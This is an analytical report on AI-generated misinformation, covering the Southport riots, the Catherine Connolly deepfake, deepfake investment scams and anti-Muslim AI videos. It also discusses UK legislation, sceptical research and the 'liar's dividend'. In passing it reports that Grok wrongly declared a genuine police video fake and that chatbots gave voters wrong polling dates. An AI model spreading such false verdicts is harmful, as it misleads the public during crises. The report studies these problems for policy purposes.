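In July 2024 an attacker murdered three young girls in Southport, in the north-west of England. Days of rioting followed, in which migrant communities were attacked and police officers were injured. This is by far the gravest case, and it is well established that false information played a part. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the lack of facts about the suspect had "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". Extremist groups then used the rumours to organise anti-Muslim protests.

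It is much less clear how much of that AI caused. CETaS points to Channel3Now, a website that published a false name for the suspect. It says someone set the site up through a service that offers AI-written content to people who want "passive income", and that the site used AI to repackage articles so they looked more credible. There seems to have been little human editing. The site's owners could earn advertising money from a story that drew many readers, whether or not it was true.

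CETaS describes Channel3Now as the original publisher of the name, but its evidence about how the site worked doesn't show who made the name up. Stockwell says sites of this type scrape social media and turn trending topics into polished stories. If Channel3Now did that here, a person had probably posted the name already. The software would still have contributed by making the rumour look like news, but less than if it had invented the name.

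People also used AI tools to make propaganda once the anger had started. This included songs with calls to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker, and images of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatures of Muslims. The songs and images were plainly meant to stir up violence, but nobody seems to have shown that a particular rioter heard or saw them before going out.

There would probably still have been riots without AI. Anyone could have typed the false name, and people did most of what followed, including repeating it, embroidering it and turning up in the street. A more defensible claim is that automated sites make such rumours more likely to reach a large audience in the first hours, when it matters most. CETaS cites research that found 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, many with little or no human oversight. With that many sites covering the same trending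 topics, one of them will probably publish the next false name too.

After a driver rammed a car into the crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, speculation spread that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker. Stockwell reports that 40% of this speculation came from inauthentic accounts, which seemed to be run for revenue from engagement. That is a large share, but it suggests that real people were behind more than half.

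### The Catherine Connolly video

Late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a video appeared that imitated the Nine O'Clock News on RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, the presenter Sharon Ní Bheoláin seemed to announce that Catherine Connolly, one of the two remaining candidates, had withdrawn (Culloty, 2025, *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation*). The video also claimed that the election was cancelled and that the other candidate, Heather Humphreys, had won.

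The video was far better made than the Starmer clips. Aidan O'Brien of EDMO Ireland, a research hub on disinformation, thought it showed much more attention to detail than other deepfakes O'Brien had seen. But its audience was much smaller. It had tens of thousands of views on Facebook before Meta removed it, according to Trinity College Dublin.

It is unclear who gained from the video. A commentator in the Irish Examiner's *Who's behind the Catherine Connolly deepfake video, and why?* suggested that a deepfake vendor might have made it to advertise its work, since disrupting democracy is "big business". That would explain the high quality, but it is a guess. The video would have been an odd way to support Humphreys, because viewers who believed that Humphreys had already won had no reason to vote.

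Connolly won the election. The documented consequences were that she made a formal complaint, the video was removed, and a parliamentary committee held a hearing on AI and democracy in November. The fear is that a similar fake could decide a closer race. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's electoral commission, called more such videos "inevitable" in the Irish Examiner and said the potential was "off the charts".

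Connolly won, but the video may still have kept some voters at home. It came out early enough for broadcasters and the candidate to deny it before polling day. If it had come out at noon on polling day, they would have had only a few hours to respond. It's hypothetical but plausible that a fake released that late could change the result in a constituency where a few hundred votes separate the candidates.

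International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, records many other false claims in the same campaign, including ones that tied Connolly to Hamas and the Freemasons, and Humphreys to the Orange Order, a Protestant organisation. Some of the posts against the two candidates used generative AI, but smears like these are much older than the technology.

### Adverts for fake investments

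The harm from AI fakes is probably most obvious in scams. In 2024 the consultancy Fenimore Harper described adverts in which a deepfake of the then Prime Minister recommended an investment platform. Others used Elon Musk or the BBC newsreader Sophie Raworth. The platform was fake, and its operators would try to steal money from anyone who signed up. Many of the adverts imitated short news reports, combining deepfaked video, real footage with a new voice, and altered news tickers.

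Fenimore Harper later saw hundreds more of these adverts. It is unclear how many people lost money to them, so even here only the attempts are documented. But the fear of harm rests on very few assumptions, because an advert can cause a loss even if only one viewer believes it. The scammer gets the viewer's money, and the platform gets paid for the advert. The same is true of the fake doctors selling health products, whose customers may also damage their health.

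AI adds more to this kind of fraud than it did to the rumours about Southport. A claim that the Prime Minister recommends an investment is far more persuasive when it comes from a familiar face and voice on what looks like the evening news than when it is only written down. Scammers have also begun to time their frauds around elections. CETaS listed financial scams, along with attempts to reduce turnout, among the new ways people misused AI around elections in 2025.

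### Videos of Muslims making demands

On 2 December 2026, Full Fact exposed as fake a clip of a woman objecting to church bells because they disturb Muslims. The clip belongs to a popular genre. Full Fact's *Video supposedly showing Muslim woman telling people to ‘cover up’ is fake* (2026) had dealt with another example five weeks earlier. Both clips make viewers angry at an invented woman who wants other people to change how they live.

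In May 2026 the BBC traced many anti-immigration AI videos to makers overseas. Some showed the House of Commons full of men in traditional Arab dress imposing Sharia law, and others showed fake interviews with women in hijabs who wanted the UK to be more Islamic. Two people told the BBC that they ran an account with more than 20 million views, which showed dirty, decaying British cities in 2050. Several videos from the same creators presented Islamic countries as idyllic. A committed opponent of Islam would be unlikely to post these, which suggests that the creators post whatever gets views, as Stockwell's account of the "shadow influencer" economy would predict.

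The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a similar mixture at an account called Britain Today. Many of its posts used AI images, but others took real footage out of context or added offensive captions. Without AI, the account could presumably have carried on with real footage, but it would have had to find footage that fitted, whereas a generator can make images every day that provoke exactly the outrage the audience wants.

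The documented facts are a large audience and a business that seems to depend on hostility to Muslims. The feared consequences are abuse, attacks and a lasting change in how people see their neighbours, but nobody seems to have traced a specific assault to one of these videos. The Southport riots give good reason to take the risk seriously, because the rioters acted on a false belief about who was to blame. But people had just learned of three murders, and a complaint about church bells is a much weaker provocation. Any serious damage from videos like this is probably cumulative.

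### Labels and provenance

In June 2026 Full Fact was still asking for a law requiring large platforms, search engines and AI systems to label AI-generated content consistently. It also wanted compulsory standards for provenance, meaning information attached to a file about where it came from and how someone has changed it. Google's SynthID already does part of this for material from Google's own tools, and TikTok's own rules already require labels on realistic AI content.

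Two of the cases suggest that labels will help less than people might hope. Some of the Starmer videos carried the words "generated by AI", yet Full Fact noticed that many commenters on one of these, about a curfew, seemed to think it was real. The account behind the Connolly video had "AI" in its name, "RTÉ News AI". The makers chose these notices and had no interest in making them prominent, so a large, standard label from the platform might work better. But platforms would still have to detect fakes made with tools that leave no marker, and a label on AI video would not have helped with a false name in a written article.

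### The Representation of the People Bill

The law Full Fact most hopes to change is the Representation of the People Bill, an elections bill that would lower the voting age to 16. The charity wants it to include rules on deepfakes, openness about who pays for political adverts and stronger powers for the Electoral Commission. According to LBC, it has called for a criminal offence of making deepfake videos of politicians. Several MPs from different parties supported this when the Commons first debated the Bill on 2 March 2026. The Conservative James Cleverly was more cautious, supporting "sensible, proportionate measures" to label AI material.

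The Bill completed its Commons stages in September 2026, and peers voted it through to its next stage in the Lords that month (The Cambridge Town Owl, *The Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). It was still before the Lords at the start of December. On 30 November several peers pressed for a ban on AI fakes of politicians and candidates, and the government refused. Ministers argued that there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online (Mortimer, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, 2026).

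The Labour peer Ayesha Hazarika raised the case of the Conservative MP George Freeman. In October 2025 a fake video showed him defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime. Mortimer explains that a politician in this position could sue for defamation, but suing is expensive and the people who make the fakes are often anonymous. No one appears to have been prosecuted for malicious communications over a political deepfake, because the legal bar is high and the law is uncertain.

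The government's objection is a good one if the offence requires proof that someone used AI, since even Full Fact can often say only that AI use is "likely". But Freeman's case depends on whether Freeman said the words, and Freeman and the people who were there can answer that without detection software. Parliament could make it an offence to pass off invented words as a real person's, with exceptions for satire and obvious jokes, and leave AI out of the definition.

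A larger difficulty is that many of the makers are out of reach. The fakers the BBC reported on were overseas, the owners of the curfew accounts never replied to Full Fact, and British police can't easily arrest people whose identity and location they don't know. Losing the income might do more to deter those who make fakes for money. That is a reason to pay more attention to CETaS's proposal that Ofcom look at the advertising revenue behind AI-made disinformation as part of its consultation on fraudulent advertising, due in summer 2026.

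### What the Online Safety Act leaves out

Britain has a law on harmful content online, the Online Safety Act 2023, but it covers very little of this harm. In 2019, the government planned for companies to take active measures against harmful disinformation. A 2021 draft would have let Ofcom regulate legal content that risked significant harm to adults, but ministers removed those powers in late 2022. The final Act kept the Online Information Advisory Committee, which now advises Ofcom, but Ofcom has few powers over disinformation.

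Ofcom can act on misinformation only if it is illegal or harms children, as the Labour MP Chi Onwurah complained to PoliticsHome. An investment scam is fraud, and a sexual deepfake of a politician would probably break the law. But fakes about a made-up curfew, a made-up defection or an invented woman who hates church bells are mostly lawful. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described the wider law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them.

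Full Fact wants large platforms and AI companies to be required to assess and reduce the main risks their systems create, as large platforms and search engines already are in the EU. The Advisory Committee accepts that disinformation does real damage to specific people, but thinks overreacting may be the greater danger, because any measures strong enough to eliminate disinformation would also end an open society. It prefers focused work on particular harms such as fraud and foreign interference. Of the cases here, that approach would suit the scams best and the church bells worst.

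### CETaS's plan for the next crisis

CETaS concentrates on emergencies, when there is less time to debate what the law should be. It wants the government to have a response plan for AI threats that sets out which indicators to monitor and how severe a threat must be before officials step in. AI companies would share data with the government through agreed channels, and with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Schools, universities and the public would get guidance on checking facts.

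Chatbots would also show a pop-up warning that their answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding. Grok, for example, wrongly said that a Metropolitan Police video of a Unite the Kingdom protest was fake, a claim that drew two million views. CETaS also suggests using AI to detect harmful posts early and chatbots to pass on accurate information.

These are still mostly proposals. In June 2026, four months after CETaS published its plan, Full Fact wrote that wider crisis planning had improved but that the UK still had no clear system for establishing what was true during a high-pressure democratic moment. The charity proposes that a statutory Information Resilience Unit run a national framework for "information incidents", also with thresholds set in advance.

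The thresholds would be difficult to set. If they are too low, officials will spend time on harmless fakes, such as those of sleeping seals, and ministers will be tempted to treat embarrassing stories as threats, but if they are too high, nobody will act until a riot has started. In the Southport case, the parliamentary inquiry blamed a lack of facts about the suspect. The quickest remedy would have been for the authorities to release more of them, which requires no power over AI.

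## The view that AI has changed misinformation less than feared

Sceptics accept that some AI fakes do harm, but they doubt that AI has made much difference. They argue that most of the misinformation people see, and most of the damage it does, would exist without AI.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study the media and how people decide what to believe, set out this view in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). Simon and Altay updated it in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), after a run of elections in which nearly half the world's population could vote. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar conclusion in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) by examining known cases one at a time. All five write mainly about political misinformation and treat scams as a separate problem, so their arguments don't cover fake investments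 or fake doctors.

### Demand limits misinformation more than supply does

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that misinformation was already very easy to produce before AI could make it almost effortless. Anyone can type a lie or put a false caption on an old photograph, and the internet is full of false posts that hardly anyone reads. They argue that extra supply would matter only if people wanted more misinformation than they could already find, and see no sign of such demand.

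They point out that the average internet user consumes very little misinformation, even though it is free and a lot of good journalism is behind a paywall. A small group of very active users consumes most of it. These people have the same access as everyone else, but tend to be strong partisans or to have little trust in institutions. Conspiracy theories are similarly easy to find worldwide, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

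People's attention is also limited. Someone who watched ten angry videos about immigration every evening before AI probably still watches about ten, some of which are now AI-generated. If that is typical, AI's share of Full Fact's checks could rise to a quarter without people seeing any more misinformation.

The argument is persuasive when applied to people who have settled opinions and a favourite source. It is much weaker for the first hours after an attack, when demand for information is clearly unmet because thousands of people want to know who did it and the police haven't said. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger effect where little information is circulating, though they see no reason why it would do better than other false content. CETaS's work on crises mostly concerns such moments, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

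Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI makes a fake cheaper to create but not to distribute. This is a good point about propagandists who have to buy adverts or build a following. It is less convincing about the fake curfew videos, because TikTok and Facebook distributed them for free, and TikTok may even have paid the people who posted them.

### What 78 election deepfakes showed

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. For each case, they asked whether anyone had meant to deceive. If so, they estimated what it would have cost to produce a similar deception without AI, for instance by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor.

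They found an intention to deceive in 39 cases, including four financial scams. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to imitate without AI. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

Researchers use the term "cheap fakes" for deceptive media made without AI, by simple editing or a false caption. Someone slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris, then the US Vice President, so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would win. The News Literacy Project, which logged misinformation about the 2024 US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

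In the most famous AI fake of that year, a phone call used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an impersonator could have recorded it about as easily. The magician who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

The difference between $1 and a few hundred dollars hardly matters to a political consultant who needs one recording, but it matters a lot to someone who makes videos in bulk. The TikTok network that NewsGuard found had posted thousands of Starmer deepfakes. If each had cost even $100 to make without AI, a thousand would have cost $100,000, and people seeking a share of TikTok's rewards would be unlikely to spend that. Kapoor and Narayanan priced the fakes one at a time, so their study doesn't address the objection that AI has made mass production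 practical.

The database also contains only the cases that somebody noticed, so it would miss a fake that fooled everyone. So would a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 78 entries is surprisingly few and that many could be missing, although the German Marshall Fund's list had only 133.

### Why better-looking fakes may add little

People mostly accept misinformation because it fits what they already think, so a crude fake is often good enough. A voter who loathes a politician will share even a badly edited picture of that politician taking a bribe, while a loyal supporter will reject the picture even if the editing is flawless.

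Simon and Altay also argue that a video's source matters more than its quality. Viewers would find poor old-phone footage broadcast by the BBC much more convincing than a perfect video posted by a stranger, because they trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the stranger's video but can hardly give the stranger that kind of reputation.

However, a deepfake can gain credibility from someone else's reputation. The fake RTÉ bulletin about Catherine Connolly came from an account with no standing, but it used the face and voice of a newsreader familiar to Irish viewers. Hoaxers did this long before AI, usually in print. In 2025 Full Fact checked a fabricated article designed to look like the Guardian's and attributed to Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary. AI makes this much easier to do with video and audio, which is a real change, though perhaps a smaller one than a new kind of deception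 would be.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also made a rough estimate in 2023 that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before misinformation gained overall. This is because AI can help reliable journalism too, and people consume far more of it. Suppose a reader sees 50 reliable stories for every false one, and AI makes the reliable ones 1% more appealing. If reading rises in proportion, that adds half a reliable story. The false stories would have to become 50% more appealing to add half a false one.

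This argument holds only if AI gives reliable news some real help. If newsrooms gain nothing, even a slight gain for misinformation makes things worse. The calculation also counts an extra true story as cancelling out an extra false one, but the true story doesn't offset the harm to a patient who has stopped taking insulin because of the false one.

Simon and Altay have since softened their position on this point. News organisations have reputations to protect and use AI cautiously, while people who invent stories have little to lose. Simon and Altay now assume that cheap, high-quality production helps people who invent stories proportionally more. They still expect this to make little difference to elections, because it doesn't make anyone want more misinformation.

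### Satire, campaigning and open use of AI

Kapoor and Narayanan found no intention to deceive in the other 39 cases in the WIRED database. Campaigning was the most common use. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read typed messages to voters. In Venezuela, journalists had AI presenters read the news so that the government couldn't punish human presenters. The 39 cases also include parodies and chatbots' mistakes.

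Simon and Altay cite a study of 91,452 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading. The AI-made posts were more cheerful than the rest and more likely to be about entertainment. Most of the AI images the campaigns shared in Argentina's 2023 election were either labelled or too obviously invented to fool anyone.

AI can have political effects even when its use is open. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won the presidency after his campaign used AI to make cute, likeable cartoons of him. Nobody mistook the cartoons for photographs, so they don't count as deceptive, but they may have helped him more than a deepfake would have. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the cartoons as ordinary propaganda that a campaign could have drawn cheaply by hand.

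The International Panel on the Information Environment reported a less reassuring figure in *Global trend of widespread role of GenAI in national elections in 2024*, which found that 69% of reported incidents were portrayed as harmful. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that half were not deceptive. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date does harm without any intent to deceive, and journalists are more likely to report harmful incidents than dull ones.

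There is also disagreement about why creators of political AI content have so often been open about using AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to reduce legal and reputational risks. The paper contrasts this with the sceptics' explanations, which stress the cost, quality and distribution of fakes. The difference matters for predictions because restraint among professionals, who have reputations to protect, is a poor guide to what the anonymous owner of a TikTok account will do.

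### What happened in the 2024 elections

CETaS, which now warns about AI and crises, produced some of the sceptics' best evidence. In 2024 it identified AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections, or about one in six. (This 112 is unrelated to Full Fact's 112 items.) That total counts each affected election once, however many fakes it had. CETaS confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes for the UK general election in July 2024, and 11 for the EU and French elections combined.

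At the end of the year, CETaS reported no conclusive evidence that AI content had directly changed the result of any major election, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*. As the headline suggests, CETaS still considered the content harmful.

Several other counts, which Simon and Altay collected, also found that AI made up only a small part of the misinformation around elections.

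| Where | What was counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Examples logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | Its own 1,695 fact checks | 1.35% |

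British fact-checkers had a similar experience, as Tobitt reported in *Politicians’ claims rather than AI fakes have kept UK election fact-checkers busy* (2024). The news agency PA Media had launched a fact-checking service for the election and published more than 30 checks in its first month. Its head of production, Wesley Johnson, said newsrooms had expected a massive rise in AI fakes but had not seen one. The team spent more time on politicians' claims, such as then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's disputed claim that Labour would raise household taxes by £2,000. Some of the doctored clips also came from politicians. Labour shared a video of Sunak, edited without AI, in which he seemed to endorse Labour's plans.

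Full Fact's editor, Steve Nowottny, told Tobitt that there were relatively few signs of deepfakes "gaining traction". The BBC had set up social media accounts for invented voters around the country to see what the platforms would show them. The accounts were shown a great many partisan posts, some with hateful comments, but no "tsunami of AI fakes".

In the United States, the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the biggest falsehoods of the final weeks of the 2024 election campaign, the stories about people eating pets and the claims about hurricane relief. But another researcher in the same article thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties.

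People who disagree with the sceptics most often cite Slovakia. Two days before its 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording seemed to show the leading pro-European candidate involved in electoral fraud. It went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate, Robert Fico, won. Simon and Altay reply that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia were already widespread in Slovakia, which would explain both the result and the recording's popularity. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the recording had no effect, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without it.

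A lack of "conclusive evidence" is generally weak reassurance, because it is hard to imagine what such evidence would look like. Simon and Altay argue more convincingly that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, the effect would probably have shown up in gaps between polls and results or in odd patterns of turnout. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. A subtle effect could still change the result of a close race.

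### How the argument has held up

Most of this evidence comes from a time when AI video was much worse. In South Africa's 2024 election, researchers found few AI fakes, and most were poor videos that people could easily recognise. In a March 2026 YouGov poll for Full Fact, only 3% of UK adults said they found it very easy to tell a genuine video from an AI one. CETaS found that disinformation in the 2025 elections had become more sophisticated and harder to debunk.

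*Don't Panic Yet* came out in July 2025, the same month that Full Fact began to see the videos about invented government rules. The sceptics' claim that AI fakes are a tiny part of misinformation no longer holds up well, at least as a description of fact-checkers' work. The shares in the table run from under 1% to about 6%, and Full Fact now puts its own at nearly a quarter. These organisations counted different things, but differences in method alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

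It has also become harder to argue that only a narrow fringe sees this material. In a poll by the think tank Demos, almost one in three UK adults recalled seeing political deepfakes in the month before May's elections. Cooke (2026) quoted Azzurra Moores of Demos as saying they were "already flooding people's social media feeds". People can be wrong about what they have seen, and seeing one deepfake in a month is far from being flooded with them. But feeds now show fakes to people who never looked for them, and an account of misinformation based on people seeking it out omits those viewers.

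The supply-and-demand argument has held up better than the claim that AI fakes are rare, because it concerns how much misinformation people consume in total, and a larger AI share doesn't show that the total has grown. Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted in 2024 that better technology would not make AI disinformation much more effective. That prediction is still open, because it depends on whether the fakes change what people believe and do.

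The argument that older forms of deception still work has held up best. In June 2026, well after AI had become routine in its work, Full Fact wrote that "misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication". It gave no figure, but its October total also suggests this, since more than three-quarters of its checks did not involve AI fakes.

The May 2026 elections are a good example. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) describes AI videos that appeared during the campaign. One fake showed voters in the street saying they would vote for Reform or Restore. An independent candidate in Glasgow shared AI videos, labelled "illustrative", of himself meeting voters and visiting a school, but none of these events had happened. Yet the charity's biggest investigation of the campaign was about bar charts. It looked at leaflets uploaded to an online archive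 in the first two weeks of April and found more than 50 with a chart or graphic. At least 14 of these made claims about local voting that were misleading, unsourced or not backed by reliable evidence. At least four used national polls as if they described the local area. Examples came from all the major parties.

A voter who believes that a party "can't win here" may well switch to another, so the claim can change a result more directly than most AI fakes can. The chart also comes from a real party with a real candidate, so the voter has more reason to trust it than an anonymous video.

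The joint study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster partly supports the sceptics. Its harm ratings were mostly low, which fits their view that most AI fakes are not dangerous. But the exceptions include scams and false cures, where a more realistic video probably does help deceive people. Kapoor and Narayanan say the same about scams.

### What the sceptics would do instead

Kapoor and Narayanan think people are tempted to blame AI because that makes the problem look solvable. They recall a 1912 US bill that would have made it a crime to edit someone's photograph without permission, but which died in the Senate. They would rather address the reasons people want false stories, such as political polarisation and distrust of the media, as well as the collapse in journalism's income over the past two decades. For scams, they want platforms to keep finding and removing the networks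 behind them.

Simon, Altay and Mercier recommend strengthening journalism and fact-checking, teaching people to judge what they see online, and developing ways to record where a file came from. Full Fact wants most of this too, and the main disagreement is over priorities. Simon and Altay think the attention given to AI distracts from restrictions on voting, the intimidation of election officials, attacks on journalists and poor regulation of campaign money. They also think warnings about elections have drawn attention away from AI-made nude images, which people use to humiliate women and drive them out of public life.

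Simon and Altay also worry about the warnings themselves. Voters who keep hearing that AI can rig an election may stop trusting the result, and governments may pass broad laws that restrict legitimate speech. But they admit that the early alarm may have helped limit disruption in 2024, and that overreacting could do less harm in the long run than doing too little.

In Britain, the sceptics' priorities would rank misleading leaflets at least as high as deepfakes. The offence that several MPs want to add to the Representation of the People Bill would not have covered any of the 14 misleading leaflets that Full Fact found. The sceptics' programme would be slow, because rebuilding local journalism or trust in politicians would take many years. Removing accounts is quicker, but new ones soon replaced those that TikTok removed over the fake curfew videos.

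## The view that the main damage is to trust in genuine information

Some researchers worry more that AI fakes will make people doubt genuine information than that people will believe the fakes. A fake can have this effect even if it fools nobody. Someone who sees ten obvious AI videos in a week learns that realistic video is easy to make, and may then dismiss genuine footage of a police officer beating a protester. The officer can also claim that the footage is AI-generated, which sounds more plausible than it would have ten years ago.

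If this view is right, evidence that few viewers believe deepfakes is not very reassuring, because the damage is to trust in true information. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, wrote in the foreword to Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) that sometimes the whole strategy is to create so much uncertainty that people stop trusting any information. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) similarly argues that deepfakes are a threat, but that looking only at disinformation is too narrow.

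Full Fact and Westminster found that 83.9% of their items were substantively false. This figure doesn't measure lost trust, but several experiments have tried to measure it.

### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) named the best-known part of this argument the "liar's dividend". This is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which works because people know that fakes exist. Most of the harms they describe come from convincing people that something happened when it didn't, but they point out that some of the most dangerous lies deny things that did happen.

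They also argued that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because a liar's excuse works only on people who know that video can be faked. School lessons and fact-checks about AI fakes could therefore make the excuse more believable, as could the news that such fakes make up nearly a quarter of Full Fact's checks.

Chesney and Citron write that a guilty person could make a deepfake that seems to contradict the accusation, although this is risky if anyone involved can expose it. They also write that journalists might hold back genuine footage of a disturbing event because they can't quickly rule out a fake. The public would then learn the truth late.

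People were dismissing genuine evidence well before today's AI tools. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives several examples. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his own derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

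Courts face a similar problem. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a military commander at the International Criminal Court who is shown a video of an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the voice. This claim can help the commander even if the judges don't believe it. Presumably the prosecution would have to spend time and money proving the recording is genuine, and a case with dozens of recordings could slow down a lot.

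In a war, there may be no trusted body to settle what is genuine. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, distinguishes real deepfakes, which lead people to believe a falsehood, from material that people wrongly think is a deepfake. Such mistakes feed a general scepticism, which people then use to reject the truth.

### Do false claims of fakery work?

Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, and 3,467 watched it on video.

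In four of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned each participant to see either no response from the politician or one of two statements attributed to the politician. Both statements called the story fake, but one played on how hard it is to know what is true and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, chose politicians who were no longer active, and told participants the truth at the end.

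Both statements raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. Playing on uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and political psychologists treat 0.2 as a medium effect.) In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim of fakery. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat less hostile.

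The same tactics mostly failed against video, so the dividend was weakest for the kind of evidence that deepfakes were supposed to discredit. Only one of four tests showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when politicians blamed their opponents. That test took place in November 2022, just after the US midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong.

It is also unclear how much politicians gain by mentioning fakes. In one experiment with 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial. It beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations and the plain denial by 0.06, but the second difference is small enough to be chance. A politician who just says "I never said that" may therefore do about as well, and politicians could say that long before AI. Plain denials may work better now than they used to because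 people have become more doubtful in general, but the experiment couldn't test this.

The claims of fakery did not measurably reduce trust in the media compared with no response. This is perhaps only slightly reassuring, because only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no response trusted the media to begin with, and one false claim is very little exposure compared with years of them.

It is also uncertain whether the claims worked by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, 44% of those who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a claim of fakery. The earlier experiments asked a vaguer question about belief and found no clear effect. Some voters may simply have liked a politician who fought back.

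In a further experiment, the same researchers found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain. That is encouraging for fact-checkers, as long as the voters who hear the denial also see the fact-check.

The main reason for caution is the age of the video results. Schiff and colleagues expected people to resist these claims because video seems hard to fake, but AI video has improved greatly since 2022. Awareness of deepfakes was already rising during their research, with the share of participants who had not heard of them falling from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. Repeating the video experiment today would provide better evidence about the liar's dividend than collecting more anecdotes.

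### Uncertainty after watching a deepfake

Besides helping liars, deepfakes might make people less sure of everything they see. In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, Vaccari and Chadwick describe a possible spiral in which fakes on social media make people uncertain, which leads to distrust and then cynicism. Cynical people then take less care over what they share, so more fakes circulate.

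They tested the first steps in an experiment published in 2020. A representative sample of 2,005 British people watched one of three versions of a BuzzFeed video in which a synthetic Barack Obama calls Donald Trump a crude name. Two short versions ended with the insult, while the full version then revealed that the actor Jordan Peele was doing the voice. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

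| Version | Said yes | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The short clips deceived about as many people as the full video did, and the small differences in the "yes" column could easily be chance. But the clips left noticeably more people unsure. This fits the argument well, because the unexplained deepfake produced doubt rather than false belief.

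The evidence on trust is much weaker. Vaccari and Chadwick found that people who answered "don't know" also reported less trust in news on social media, even after accounting for their earlier trust in it. But they estimate that the clips, by increasing uncertainty, lowered trust by only about 0.015 points on a four-step scale, equivalent to 15 in every 1,000 viewers dropping by one step. The finding also covers only news on social media, so the article's headline about "all news media" is too broad.

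The experiment had no group that watched a genuine video and no group that watched no video, so it can't show whether the short clips created doubt or the explanation removed it. Some people may also have answered "don't know" because they can't know what Obama says in private. The researchers chose at random who saw which clip, but not who became uncertain, so the uncertain viewers may have differed from the rest in some other way that explains their lower trust.

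### Warnings and labels

If awareness of fakes itself damages trust, warnings about them should make people doubt genuine material too, and there is some evidence that they do. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, describes two earlier experiments in which warnings made people more sceptical of the videos they saw, whether or not the videos were deepfakes.

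Labels can also reduce trust in genuine information. Sacha Altay, one of the sceptics about AI's effect on misinformation, and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling a news headline as AI-generated lowered people's trust in it, even when it was true or a human had written it. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole text.

This is a problem for Full Fact's proposal that platforms label AI content consistently. A label shows whether content was made with AI, but many readers will treat it as a judgment on whether the content is true. A charity that uses AI to illustrate accurate health advice could lose trust, while a real photograph with a false caption would carry no label.

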